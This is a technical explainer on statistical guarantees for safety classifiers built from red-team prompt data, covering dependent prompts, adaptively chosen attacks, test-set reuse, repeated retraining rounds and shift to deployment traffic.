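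Usunier and colleagues extend the result from one classifier to a whole family by replacing 1/n with χ/n in the Rademacher bound. For linear probes on 50 features, the complexity term alone becomes 1.10, so the bound is vacuous. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009) does the same for PAC-Bayes bounds. The rounded probe with a 220-bit description had a certified error rate of about 10% when its 10,000 training prompts were independent. With 200 groups, the certified error rate is 57% even if the probe makes no training errors.

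### Why a time order seldom helps

Another branch of the theory treats the observations as a sequence in time rather than as groups. A sequence is mixing if events in it become closer to independent as the gap between them grows. The coefficient β(*a*) measures the dependence that remains across a gap of *a* steps.

The usual proof cuts the sequence into 2μ blocks of length a and keeps every second one. The gaps make the remaining μ blocks nearly independent, and a 1994 lemma by Bin Yu bounds the error from treating them as independent. Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, use these blocks to bound the error of a whole family. Their theorem, which *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition* (2019) restates, requires the permitted failure probability δ to exceed 2(μ − 1)β(a). The number of remaining blocks, μ, replaces the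 sample size in the bound.

With 10,000 prompts and blocks of 50, μ is 100, and β(50) must be below about 0.00025 at 95% confidence. Longer blocks make that condition easier to meet but reduce the number of blocks. Zhang and Amini note that mixing coefficients are usually hard to estimate, while it is often easy to tell whether two examples are related.

Red-team data seldom fit the theorem's assumptions. A tester may return to a template after a month, and several testers may use the same published jailbreak in different weeks, so dependence between prompts need not fade with time. The order of prompts in a file may reflect only when each contractor uploaded a batch. The theorem also assumes that the sequence is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same throughout, but testers' prompts change as they learn new techniques. A continuous log of ordinary traffic more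 plausibly satisfies the mixing assumption, provided the proportions of different users and uses are stable.

### Recording groups and splitting the data

All these calculations depend on knowing which prompts are related, so the developer should record each prompt's writer, template, seed request and conversation when collecting it. Outside readers rarely get this information. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers, and none reported the dependence between prompts, which readers need to interpret a harm rate.

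Records don't show every relation between prompts, such as when two testers copy the same jailbreak from a forum. A search for near-duplicates, using shared phrases or similar embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), can find these relations. It helps to compare wrappers and requests separately, because a long wrapper can hide a repeated request, and a change of request can hide a shared wrapper.

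Each group of related prompts should go entirely to training or entirely to testing. Under a random 80–20 split of the running example, each test prompt has on average 39 of its 49 related prompts in the training set. Even if every prompt had only one near-copy, four test prompts in five would have theirs in the training set. Suppose a probe learns to recognise templates and is wrong on 2% of new prompts from familiar templates but 15% of prompts from new templates. A random split gives an error rate of about 2%, and a split by group gives 15%. Reducing the sample size to account for related prompts cannot correct this, because the random split estimates the error rate on familiar templates rather than new ones.

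When groups overlap, keeping the training and test sets separate leaves many prompts unused. For the 100 wrappers and 100 requests, the developer can train on the combinations of 80 wrappers and 80 requests, then test on the combinations of the remaining 20 wrappers and 20 requests. That gives 6,400 prompts for training and 400 for testing, and leaves 3,200 unused. Holding out whole datasets is a stricter test. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a probe's AUC (the chance that it scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt) fell from 0.996 to 0.912 under this test.

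Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, recommends splitting by person when a classifier will be used on texts from new people, but notes that this may be unnecessary if all the texts will come from people already in the data. A public safety classifier will receive prompts from new attackers, so the exception rarely applies.

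### Resampling and weighting groups

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data with replacement. For grouped data, the developer draws 200 groups at a time and keeps all their prompts (the cluster bootstrap), or also redraws the prompts within each chosen group (the hierarchical bootstrap). Anglin tested both in simulations with an average accuracy of 90% and an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value this often:

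| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Cluster bootstrap | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | 94.7% |
| Formula with effective sample size | 93.0% |
| The same, also adjusted for the number of people | 94.7% |

Both bootstraps in the table include an invented person with one correct and one incorrect text, which prevents zero-width intervals when the classifier makes no errors. With about three texts per person, the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were too wide, while the cluster bootstrap's had close to 95% coverage. With 200 groups, adjusting for the number of groups matters less, because it reduces the effective sample size by only about 1%.

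The developer also has to decide whether to weight prompts or groups equally, since the two averages can differ greatly. Suppose 190 groups have 10 prompts each and an error rate of 5%, while another 10 groups, each from one prolific tester, have 810 prompts each and an error rate of 25%. The average error rate is 21.2% if prompts are weighted equally and 6% if groups are.

The weights also affect the guarantee. For separate groups of unequal size, a bound in Zhang and Amini's survey gives an effective sample size of n² divided by the sum of the squared group sizes. In this example that is about 15 if prompts count equally, compared with 200 if groups do. Weighting groups equally therefore gives a tighter bound, but on a different error rate, so the tightness is not a reason to prefer it. Counting prompts equally is right if a few techniques will dominate real attacks in the same proportions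 as in the sample, but weighting groups equally is easier to defend if a tester's output reflects only how many hours the developer paid for.

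## Prompts chosen in response to the classifier, and test sets used more than once

Related prompts reduce the effective sample size, but they do not favour one classifier over another unless someone chose them based on the classifiers' results. Red-teamers usually do choose prompts this way. When the classifier blocks a prompt, the tester rewrites it and tries again, which is adaptive sampling. Many developers save only the attacks that worked. They may also test each new version on the same prompts that guided their changes to the previous one.

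### Keeping only the attacks that worked

Suppose the classifier now in service (the incumbent) and a proposed replacement (the challenger) each miss 10% of attacks, independently of one another. Red-teamers send 10,000 attacks to the incumbent, and the developer saves the 1,000 that it misses. The incumbent therefore misses 100% of the saved prompts, while the challenger misses about 10%. A challenger that missed 30% of all attacks, three times the incumbent's rate, would still look far better than the incumbent on these prompts. Collecting more prompts in this way makes the comparison more precise but does not remove the bias.

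A fair comparison depends on the prompts where the classifiers disagree. In this example, each classifier misses about 900 attacks that the other catches. Of these, the saved file contains only the ones the incumbent misses. If the developer recorded the number of attempts, they can still calculate the incumbent's miss rate, which is 10%. But the challenger's could be anywhere from 1% to 91%, because nobody can run it on the 9,000 discarded prompts.

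The file does suit testing a classifier that will run behind the incumbent. That classifier will receive only what the incumbent lets through, so the attacks the incumbent missed are the right ones to test it on.

Keeping only the prompts that get past the classifier also raises the proportion of label errors. Suppose testers label 10,000 prompts as attacks, but 300 of them are harmless under the policy and the classifier correctly allows them. If it also misses 1% of the 9,700 real attacks, the developer records 397 "successful attacks", 76% of which are harmless. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), a study of examples written to fool a language model, used additional workers to check every label and discarded examples with low agreement. It discarded a slightly larger share of the adversarial examples than of the others.

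### What survives when each prompt depends on the last

Suppose the developer keeps every attempt, including the blocked ones. Let rₜ be the probability that a fixed classifier f errs on prompt t, given everything before it. Given that same history, the actual loss on prompt t minus rₜ has an expected value of zero, so the running total of these differences is a martingale, a process whose expected next value, given its past, equals its present value.

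Hoeffding's proof carries over to a martingale if we take the expectation one prompt at a time, starting with the last. The result, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, has the same form as before:

P( (1/n) Σ rₜ − R̂(f) ≥ ε ) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

The earlier limits of 0.0136 for one classifier and 0.020 for the shortlist therefore stay the same.

The inequality now concerns a different error rate. The average of the rₜ describes the course of this particular exercise, not a population fixed in advance. If a tester finds a wrapper that always works and uses it 49 more times, rₜ is 1 for each of those 49 prompts. The measured and expected error rates on those prompts are equal, but neither measures how often real attackers would use the wrapper. This much weaker guarantee is the only reason the inequality needs no correction for related prompts.

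Comparisons can also remain unfair. If the testers spent the exercise attacking one candidate, the path contains a large share of that candidate's weaknesses. The ranking may then be wrong for any population of interest, even if every measured error rate lies within 0.020 of its path average.

### Why a small VC dimension is no longer enough

For an infinite family, the martingale argument needs a new measure of complexity. The classical Rademacher average fixes n prompts and then draws random signs. In the sequential version that Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010) set out in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, each prompt may depend on the signs drawn so far. The possible prompts form a binary tree: the first sign determines which of two prompts comes next, the first two signs determine which of four comes after that, and so on. The sequential Rademacher complexity is

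max over trees of E[ max over f of (1/n) Σ σₜ ℓ(f, zₜ(σ₁, …, σₜ₋₁)) ],

where zₜ is the labelled prompt at step t. Twice this quantity bounds the expected value of the largest gap, over the whole family, between path risk and measured risk. The bound holds for any adaptive process, and the worst process comes close to it. For the shortlist of 100 and 10,000 prompts, it gives 0.030.

The two kinds of complexity differ greatly for the family of all classifiers that flag a prompt when its score, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds some threshold. The family's VC dimension is 1, because no threshold can flag the lower of two scores without also flagging the higher. When prompts are independent, this is about the easiest infinite family to learn.

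An adversary can nevertheless make the learner err in every round:

1. The correct threshold could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the adversary sends a prompt with a score of 0.5.
2. The learner predicts a label, and the adversary declares the opposite label to be correct.
3. That answer confines the threshold to one half of the interval. The adversary sends the midpoint of that half and repeats the procedure.

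However many rounds are played, the learner is wrong in every one, even though some threshold would have been right in all of them. The problem remains even if the labels are fixed in advance. If the true threshold is drawn at random and only the adversary knows it, the threshold is equally likely to lie on either side of each midpoint, so the learner still errs half the time.

The Littlestone dimension measures this weakness. It is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree of prompts for which the family has a classifier matching the labels along each path. *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020) notes that it is never smaller than the VC dimension and can be larger by any amount. It is infinite for thresholds, and therefore also for linear probes with real-valued features, which include thresholds on a single feature. The bound of 0.265 for 50-feature probes therefore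 has no counterpart for adversarially chosen prompts, whatever the sample size. The same paper also notes that ERM can fail in this setting on families that other methods can learn.

This result is weaker when scores have finite precision. A score stored in 16 bits has only 65,536 possible values, so bisection can force at most 16 errors on a learner that always predicts with the majority of the remaining thresholds. Rakhlin and colleagues show that replacing the jump at the threshold with a gradual ramp also makes the family learnable.

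For linear scores with bounded weights and inputs, their results give the same limit on complexity as for independent data. But at n = 10,000, their conversion from scores to a ramp loss multiplies this limit by about 3,900 and by the slope of the ramp, which makes the generalisation bound vacuous. They leave open whether the logarithms that produce most of the factor of 3,900 are necessary.

Testers are rarely as hostile as a worst-case adversary. *Online Learning* (2011) defines a complexity measure that depends on how the data are generated. It equals the classical Rademacher complexity when the data are independent, and it never exceeds the worst-case sequential Rademacher complexity. But to use it, a developer would need to describe mathematically how testers choose prompts.

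### Logging the probability of each choice

When a program chooses the attacks, the developer can record how likely each choice was and correct for it. Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data*, analyse ERM with such corrections. For a program that puts harmful requests into jailbreak wrappers, the procedure is:

1. Draw a request X from a fixed population, independently in each round.
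2. Use the results so far to set the probability gₜ(a | X) of choosing each wrapper a, and keep every probability above a floor.
3. Draw a wrapper A with those probabilities, and log gₜ(A | X) with the prompt and its label.
4. Choose the classifier with the lowest weighted average loss, where each prompt has weight g\*(A | X)/gₜ(A | X) and g\* is the wrapper's share in the target population.

Suppose there are ten wrappers, and the developer wants the miss rate when all ten are equally common. In four rounds out of five, the program uses the wrapper that has worked best, and in the fifth it picks one of the ten at random. It therefore uses the best wrapper with probability 0.82 and each of the others with probability 0.02. If the classifier misses 40% of attacks with the best wrapper and 5% with the rest, the target miss rate is 8.5%, but the expected unweighted miss rate is 33.7%. Weighting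 prompts with the best wrapper by 0.1/0.82 = 0.12 and the others by 0.1/0.02 = 5 brings the expected estimate back to 8.5%.

Large weights make the estimate noisier. When the largest possible weight, γ, stays the same throughout, Bibaut and colleagues prove a bound on excess risk of order √(γ/n) for parametric families. In the example, 10,000 prompts therefore provide about as much information as 2,000 independent ones. If all wrappers have a target weight of 1 instead of a share, γ is the inverse of the probability floor.

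Red-team programs often explore less as they learn. If the share of random choices falls as t^(−β), the bound on excess risk falls only as n^(−(1−β)/2). With β = 1/3, halving the bound takes eight times as many prompts, instead of the four times needed when the share stays constant.

Bibaut and colleagues tested the method on 51 classification datasets turned into adaptive experiments of 100,000 rounds, where the goal was to predict the outcome of each choice. The weights clearly improved linear models but made little difference to decision trees. The team explains that the linear models could not represent the true relationship, so their best fit depended on which examples were common. A linear probe probably has the same limitation.

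Human red-teamers can't supply these probabilities, because a tester doesn't know the chance of having written one prompt instead of another. For prompts that never occurred to the tester, that chance may be zero, and no weight can correct for that. An attacking language model does assign a probability to its own text, but if the typical token has a probability of one half, a 100-token prompt has a probability of 2^(−100), and the inverse of that is useless as a weight.

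The developer can also estimate the weights. Van der Laan gives bounds for this case that add the error in the weights to the usual statistical error. The developer still needs a credible model of how the testers chose prompts.

### Choosing which prompts to label

Known probabilities are easier to obtain when the developer doesn't choose the prompts and only decides which ones an expert should label. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008), the learner sets a probability pₜ for each prompt, based on the prompt and earlier labels, and requests the label with that probability. Each labelled prompt gets the weight 1/pₜ.

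The probability of requesting a prompt's label may depend on the prompt and on what came before it, but not on the label itself. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) states this condition formally. Saving only successful attacks violates it, because whether a prompt is saved then depends on whether the classifier's answer matched the label.

For a finite list of candidates, Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that every weighted error rate is within

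(√2/p_min) × √( ln(2K/δ) / n )

of the true one, where n counts all the prompts seen and p_min is the smallest query probability. Their proof applies Azuma's inequality to each candidate and a union bound to the list. The weighted loss rarely takes its largest value, so a martingale version of Bernstein's inequality, due to David Freedman, gives a tighter limit when errors are rare. For the shortlist of 100, 10,000 prompts and 95% confidence, with all constants included:

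| Smallest query probability | Beygelzimer and colleagues | Freedman, for a candidate with a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.041 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.081 | 0.013 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.032 |

Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a method that needs no floor. It discards candidates once their weighted error is clearly above the lowest. Under 0–1 loss, it requests a label for a prompt exactly when the surviving candidates disagree on it. For the shortlist, the excess risk after 10,000 prompts is at most 0.32 with 95% confidence, a much looser bound than the 0.041 from labelling everything. Under suitable conditions, however, the number of labels requested grows roughly as the best error rate times n, plus a term of order √(n ln K). At a best error rate of 5%, this is about 700 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

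This method has a serious gap for safety. If all the surviving candidates miss the same kind of attack, the learner never requests a label for it, so the method can find the best candidate without showing how poorly it performs.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) extends information-theoretic bounds to this kind of active learning, because an adaptive query rule violates the sampling assumptions of the standard bounds.

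### Keeping a random sample as well

A simpler safeguard is for the developer to collect a random sample without reference to any classifier's results and use it only for evaluation. The testers can then attack freely, and their prompts can go into training. If 2,000 of the 10,000 prompts form this sample, the shortlist bound on excess risk rises from 0.041 to 0.091, but the bound applies to a population the developer has chosen.

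The sample has to contain enough attacks to study how often the classifier misses them. If one request in a thousand is an attack, 2,000 random requests are enough to study false alarms but include only about two attacks. To collect more, the developer could assign harmful requests to testers at random and reserve each tester's first attempt, written before any feedback from the classifier. Those attempts may still resemble one another, so the corrections for groups apply.

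*Dynabench* (2021) describes a platform for collecting examples that fool language models. It recommends training models on a mix of adversarial and ordinary data and testing them on both. It also warns that adversarial collection becomes more expensive as models improve, because fewer attempts succeed and people still have to check the successes.

The developer might also label a random subset of the testers' prompts. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) studies how well random subsets represent a stream chosen by an adaptive adversary. Even a perfectly representative subset would represent only the prompts that these testers sent.

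### What it costs to reuse a test set

Developers can spoil a test set by using it to decide what to try next, even if its prompts are independent and correctly labelled. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, with 10,000 random features and labels unrelated to the features. They kept the features whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest in a vote. The resulting classifier was right on over 63% of the held-out examples, although no classifier could exceed 50% on new ones.

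*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that ignores the features. The attacker submits k random lists of labels, keeps those that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote. On 10,000 test prompts, 100 submissions should raise the measured accuracy from 50% to about 52%, and 1,000 submissions to about 57%. A safety team would unintentionally produce a similar effect by keeping every small change that improves the test score.

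The union bound gives a price for reuse. Each reply from the test set may influence the next candidate, so the bound has to cover every candidate that could have come up under any sequence of replies. The allowance for sampling error comes from the shortlist formula, with the number of these possible candidates in place of K. With 100 candidates actually tested, 10,000 prompts and 95% confidence, it depends on how much the developer learns along the way:

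| What the developer sees after each test | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Nothing until all 100 candidates are final | 0.020 |
| Pass or fail, with at most five passes | 0.035 |
| Pass or fail, with no limit on passes | 0.060 |
| The exact number of errors | 0.21 |

Splitting the prompts into 100 fresh test sets of 100 each would give 0.20, slightly better than reusing the whole set with exact scores. The row for five passes is based on SparseValidate, a method by Dwork and colleagues that stops answering once the rarer of two test outcomes has occurred a fixed number of times.

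Reusing a test set doesn't loosen the bound if the bound already covers every candidate the developer might choose. A developer who lists 100 finished classifiers in advance can look at their scores in any order and still use the bound of 0.020. The VC bound of 0.265 covers all 50-feature probes, however often the developer returns to the data.

Blum and Hardt propose the Ladder mechanism, which releases a candidate's score, rounded to a multiple of η, only if it beats the previous best by a margin η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score. Since the score can improve only about 1/η times, the number of possible histories stays small. For η = 0.05, their theorem implies that the reported best error is within 0.15 of the true best after 100 candidates, and within 0.17 after 10,000. With exact scores, the union bound would become vacuous long before 10,000 candidates.

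A margin of 0.05 is too coarse for a good safety classifier, however, because once the reported error reaches 5%, no further improvement can appear. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that uses the data to set the margin at one standard error of the difference in error between two candidates. If those candidates disagree on 2% of 10,000 prompts, the margin is about 0.0014. Their theorem does not cover this version, and they call its significance test primarily heuristic.

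Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout returns the training average when it is close to the held-out average. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. The noise limits how much any single example can affect the answers, an approach the same group introduced in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. Its theorem requires far more data than that experiment used. To answer 100 tests to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, it requires about 1.4 million held-out examples, even with the smallest budget.

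Ordinary reuse of a test set is often less harmful than these bounds allow. Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams and found little overfitting. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the usual leaderboard. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who check only whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are in effect already using the Ladder.

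According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a Ladder with M separate accounts needs on the order of M/ε³ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to keep the error within ε. Five teams sharing one test set therefore need about five times as much test data as a single team.

### Stopping when the result looks good

A developer who tests a single fixed classifier can also underestimate its error rate by checking the rate as labels arrive and stopping when it looks low. If the developer computes an ordinary 95% interval after every prompt and continues for long enough, at least one of the intervals is certain to miss the true rate.

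A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the true rate, however many prompts the developer uses. The simplest construction gives the interval after t prompts a failure probability of δ/(t(t + 1)). These probabilities add up to δ, and Beygelzimer and colleagues divide δ in the same way to make their excess-risk bound hold at every stage. After 10,000 prompts, the margin is ±0.033, compared with ±0.0136 for a sample size fixed in advance. If the developer plans to check the results only ten times, once every 1,000 prompts, the final margin is ±0.017.

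The martingale inequality makes the same construction valid for adaptively chosen prompts, with the path average as its target. The guarantee still holds if testing stops early, but it doesn't cover a new classifier designed in response to the results.

### Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

Red-teaming often runs in rounds. Testers find the current classifier's failures, the developer adds them to the training data, and the testers attack the new version. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) ask whether this process keeps improving the classifier.

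They make the generous assumptions that the family contains a perfect classifier, that the testers can sample evenly from all the current classifier's errors, and that sample size is no constraint. In each round the developer mixes the original data with the errors from all earlier rounds, then trains a classifier with an error rate of at most ε on that mixture. The final system takes a majority vote of the classifiers from all rounds.

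Three rounds of training reduce the error from order ε to order ε², provided the original data resemble the target population. Each new classifier does well on the prompts its predecessors got wrong, so two of the three seldom fail on the same prompt. If the original data come from the target population and every part of the mixture has equal weight, adding up the possible overlaps shows that the majority vote is wrong on at most 6ε² of prompts, or 1.5% when ε = 5%.

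Further rounds are not guaranteed to reduce the error. Shirali and colleagues construct cases in which the vote's error stays at or above ε²/8, no matter how many rounds the developer runs or how they weight the data and the votes. As failures accumulate, later classifiers can misclassify prompts that earlier ones handled correctly. Another design runs the three-round process three times, directs each new run at the earlier runs' failures, and takes a vote of the three results. This reduces the error to order ε³ but requires nine rounds of training.

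Wrong labels make repeated rounds worse. Suppose 8% of prompts are labelled at random, and the classifier disagrees with half of those labels. If it also errs on another 1% of all prompts, four fifths of its apparent failures come from the randomly labelled group. Mixing all the apparent failures equally with the original data raises that group's share from 8% to 44% in one round. Shirali and colleagues prove that, when the randomly labelled share exceeds ε, such prompts can come to make up a substantial part of the data.

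They also simulated the process on an image dataset and a language dataset, using only examples that a base model had classified correctly, so that zero error was possible. The majority vote's error levelled off above zero on both. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* reports a more encouraging result. Performance on the validation sets was only beginning to level off when the team stopped after 20 rounds. Workers fooled the model less often as the team updated it, but their success rate stayed about the same when the model was not updated. This suggests that the decline came from better models rather than from tired or less inventive workers.

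## From red-team data to deployment traffic

Even when red-team prompts are sampled independently and labelled correctly, they represent only the population they came from, and a deployed safety classifier receives inputs from a different one. Let S be the source population behind the red-team sample and T the target population, the deployment traffic. The mix of inputs may differ, for example because users paste in longer documents than testers do. Harmful prompts are usually far more common in S because testers' job is to write attacks. The meaning of the label can also change if the developer revises the policy after annotation.

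These changes need different remedies. A developer who knows the new frequency of harm can correct for it with arithmetic. A new mix of inputs requires reweighting the existing data or collecting new data, and a new policy requires new labels.

### When harm is rare

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of harmful prompts and 0.5% of harmless ones, and one deployment prompt in 10,000 is harmful. In a million prompts, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 1.8% of the flagged prompts are harmful. On a red-team set that is half harmful, the same rates would make 99.4% of the flagged prompts harmful.

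The detection rate is an average over harmful prompts and the false-alarm rate is an average over harmless ones, so both carry over to deployment if only the frequency of harmful prompts changes. The share of alerts that are real, the overall error rate and the F1 score do not carry over. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes about 33,000 independent harmless prompts without a false alarm.

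The developer must also change the threshold for deployment. If the score is an accurate probability of harm on the half-harmful sample, the developer must divide its odds by 9,999 to get the odds in deployment. A score of 99% then corresponds to a deployment probability of about 1%. The earlier weights of 99 and 1 put the cut-off at that probability, so a developer using them should flag only prompts with a red-team score above about 99%.

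*Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Vogel, Achab and colleagues, 2020) builds the correction into training. If harmful prompts make up a share p′ of the sample and p of deployment traffic, each harmful prompt gets the weight p/p′ and each harmless one (1 − p)/(1 − p′). Here the weights are 0.0002 and 2.0. These weights only make the expected error count match deployment, so the developer still has to add a penalty for missing harmful prompts.

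Their bound on excess risk is loose. With 10,000 prompts, half of them harmful, the bound is at least 0.35 at 95% confidence, before allowing for the complexity of the family. If only 10% of the sample is harmful, the bound exceeds 6. For the shortlist of 100, the earlier limit of 3.0 percentage points on each error rate bounds excess risk at 0.06 for any frequency of harm in deployment, provided half the sample is harmful.

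The same weights work for any recorded category whose share differs between the sample and deployment, as long as the prompts within it are alike in both. Suppose coding requests make up 10% of the harmless sample but 40% of harmless traffic, and the classifier flags 2% of coding requests and 0.2% of other harmless prompts. The false-alarm rate is then 0.38% on the sample and 0.92% in deployment. The bound grows without limit as a category's share of the sample approaches zero.

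Experts can check the false alarms in deployment data but will rarely find the misses. Of the million prompts above, the classifier leaves 995,000 unflagged, and 10 of those are attacks. An expert who reads 1,000 unflagged prompts at random has about a 1% chance of finding even one attack.

### Measuring the difference with unlabelled prompts

Often nobody has recorded the categories that changed. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) use the candidate classifiers to measure how far apart two populations are. Let d be the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the pair disagrees on S and how often it disagrees on T (half of the paper's "divergence"). Let h\* be the classifier with the lowest combined error on the two populations, and let λ be that error, R_S(h\*) + R_T(h\*).

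The bound follows from the fact that if f is wrong on a prompt, either h\* is wrong too or the two disagree:

R_T(f) ≤ R_T(h\*) + (disagreement of f and h\* on T)
≤ R_T(h\*) + (disagreement of f and h\* on S) + d
≤ R_T(h\*) + R_S(h\*) + R_S(f) + d = R_S(f) + d + λ.

If f is wrong on 5% of red-team prompts, d is 7%, and the best joint classifier is wrong on 2% of red-team prompts and 4% of traffic, then f is wrong on at most 18% of traffic.

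Estimating d needs no labels. The shortlist of 100 has 4,950 pairs, and 10,000 unlabelled prompts from each population are enough to estimate every difference to within 0.035 at 95% confidence. For the 50-feature probes, the theorem's allowance for error in estimating d from the same data is 1.27, which makes the bound vacuous. Reducing that allowance to 0.05 would take about 11 million prompts from each population.

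For probes, d is also likely to be large. If some linear probe can tell traffic from red-team prompts with 90% accuracy on each, it flags 90% of the traffic and 10% of the red-team prompts. Its rate of disagreement with a probe that flags nothing therefore differs by 80 percentage points between the two populations, so d is at least 0.8.

λ is harder to estimate because it requires labelled traffic. A large λ means that no classifier in the family does well on both populations, so the developer can't identify a good one from red-team data alone. But when attacks are rare, a small λ doesn't show that a classifier catches them. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a joint classifier could miss every attack in deployment and add only 0.01 percentage points to λ. The developer can avoid this by applying the bound to attacks alone, but estimating d then requires a sample of deployment attacks,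 which is hard to collect because 99.99% of unlabelled traffic is harmless.

Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training that minimises α times the error on labelled traffic plus (1 − α) times the error on red-team data. The red-team part can bias the result by up to (1 − α)(d + λ), where d + λ is 0.13 with the values above. For the shortlist and 10,000 red-team prompts, the bound on excess risk from Hoeffding's inequality is smallest at α = 1 once the developer has about 245 labelled traffic prompts, so the red-team data are best ignored. With only 100 traffic prompts, the best α is about 0.09 and the bound is 0.29. In the paper's experiments on classifying the sentiment of reviews, intermediate values of α did better than using either source alone or weighting all examples equally. A random sample of 245 traffic prompts would almost certainly include no attacks, so dropping the red-team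 data makes sense only for false alarms.

### Weighting prompts by how common they are in deployment

If the labelling rule is the same in both populations, the developer can correct for their different mixes of prompts by weighting each prompt, as for logged choices. Prompt x gets the importance weight w(x) = T(x)/S(x), its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the sample.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that the extra noise depends mainly on the average squared weight over the sample population, d₂. If M is the largest weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier on a list of K has a deployment error above its weighted measured error by at most

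√( 2d₂ ln(K/δ) / n ) + 2M ln(K/δ) / (3n).

Suppose long prompts make up 60% of deployment traffic, and the sample contains fewer of them. For the shortlist of 100, 10,000 prompts and 95% confidence, with all constants included:

| Long prompts in the sample | Second moment d₂ | n/d₂ | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 10,000 | 0.040 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 2,600 | 0.079 |
| 1% | 36 | 280 | 0.26 |
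| 0.1% | 360 | 28 | vacuous |
| None | infinite | 0 | no bound |

The error itself can depend on d₂, not only the upper bound on it. Cortes and colleagues prove that if the family contains a classifier that is always wrong, then with some small fixed probability at least one weighted estimate is off by √((d₂ − 1)/(4n)) or more. With 1% long prompts, this lower bound is 3 percentage points.

The guarantee still holds for unbounded weights if d₂ is finite, but it is weaker, and its allowance shrinks only as n^(−3/8), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 50-feature probes, the allowance is 0.68 with no shift, and the guarantee is vacuous at d₂ = 3.8. In a simulated two-dimensional problem where the sample was much more concentrated than the target population, weighted ERM still had an error close to 50% after 5,000 training examples, because a few outliers with enormous weights dominated the result.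 The developer can cap the weights, but that brings back some of the bias, and the paper warns that capping does not always help.

In practice nobody knows T(x)/S(x) for a given text, so people usually estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish traffic from red-team prompts. If the two samples are the same size, a prompt that the classifier assigns to traffic with probability t gets the weight t/(1 − t), which is 99 at t = 0.99. The weights become more extreme as the two populations become easier to tell apart.

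### What a red-team prompt is worth in traffic prompts

The divergence d counts every difference between the populations, including differences that don't affect which classifier is best. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, ask instead whether a classifier that is nearly the best on the source must also be nearly the best on the target. Write Δ_S(f) and Δ_T(f) for the excess risk of f on the two populations. A number ρ is a transfer exponent if, for some constant C, every f in the family satisfies

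Δ_T(f)^ρ ≤ C × Δ_S(f).

Generalisation bounds that extend from red-team data to deployment traffic mostly assume that the same classifier is best on both. Otherwise, the bound must also include the excess risk on deployment traffic of the classifier that is best on red-team data.

An exponent above 1 arises when the sample has few prompts near the decision boundary. Suppose the family consists of thresholds on a score, and traffic is spread evenly around the best threshold. Red-teamers mostly write blatant attacks, so the density of their prompts is proportional to the distance from that threshold. A threshold that is off by t then misclassifies a share of traffic proportional to t, but a share of red-team prompts proportional to t². This gives ρ = 2, so an excess risk of 1% on red-team data can mean an excess risk of 10% on traffic.

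The exponent also sets a price. No method can guarantee an excess risk on the target below a constant times the smaller of

(V/n_S)^( 1/((2 − β)ρ) ) and (V/n_T)^( 1/(2 − β) ),

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of labelled source and target examples, and β rises from 0 towards 1 as ambiguous prompts become rarer (here it is the same in both populations). Setting the two equal gives n_T = V(n_S/V)^(1/ρ), the number of traffic prompts that would be worth as much as the red-team sample. For the 50-feature probes, taking C = 1 and ignoring the other constants:

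| Exponent ρ | Traffic excess risk allowed by 1% on the source | Traffic prompts worth as much as 10,000 red-team prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 4.6% | 1,700 |
| 2 | 10% | 710 |
| 3 | 22% | 300 |

*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) gives a simpler version without V, in which n source examples are as useful as n^(1/ρ) target examples. For example, 10,000 source examples are as useful as 100 target examples when ρ = 2.

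The exponent can also be below 1 if the source has more prompts near the boundary than the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this super-transfer, because source examples are then more useful than target examples. This is a reason to collect borderline attacks and hard benign cases, even though they are rare in traffic.

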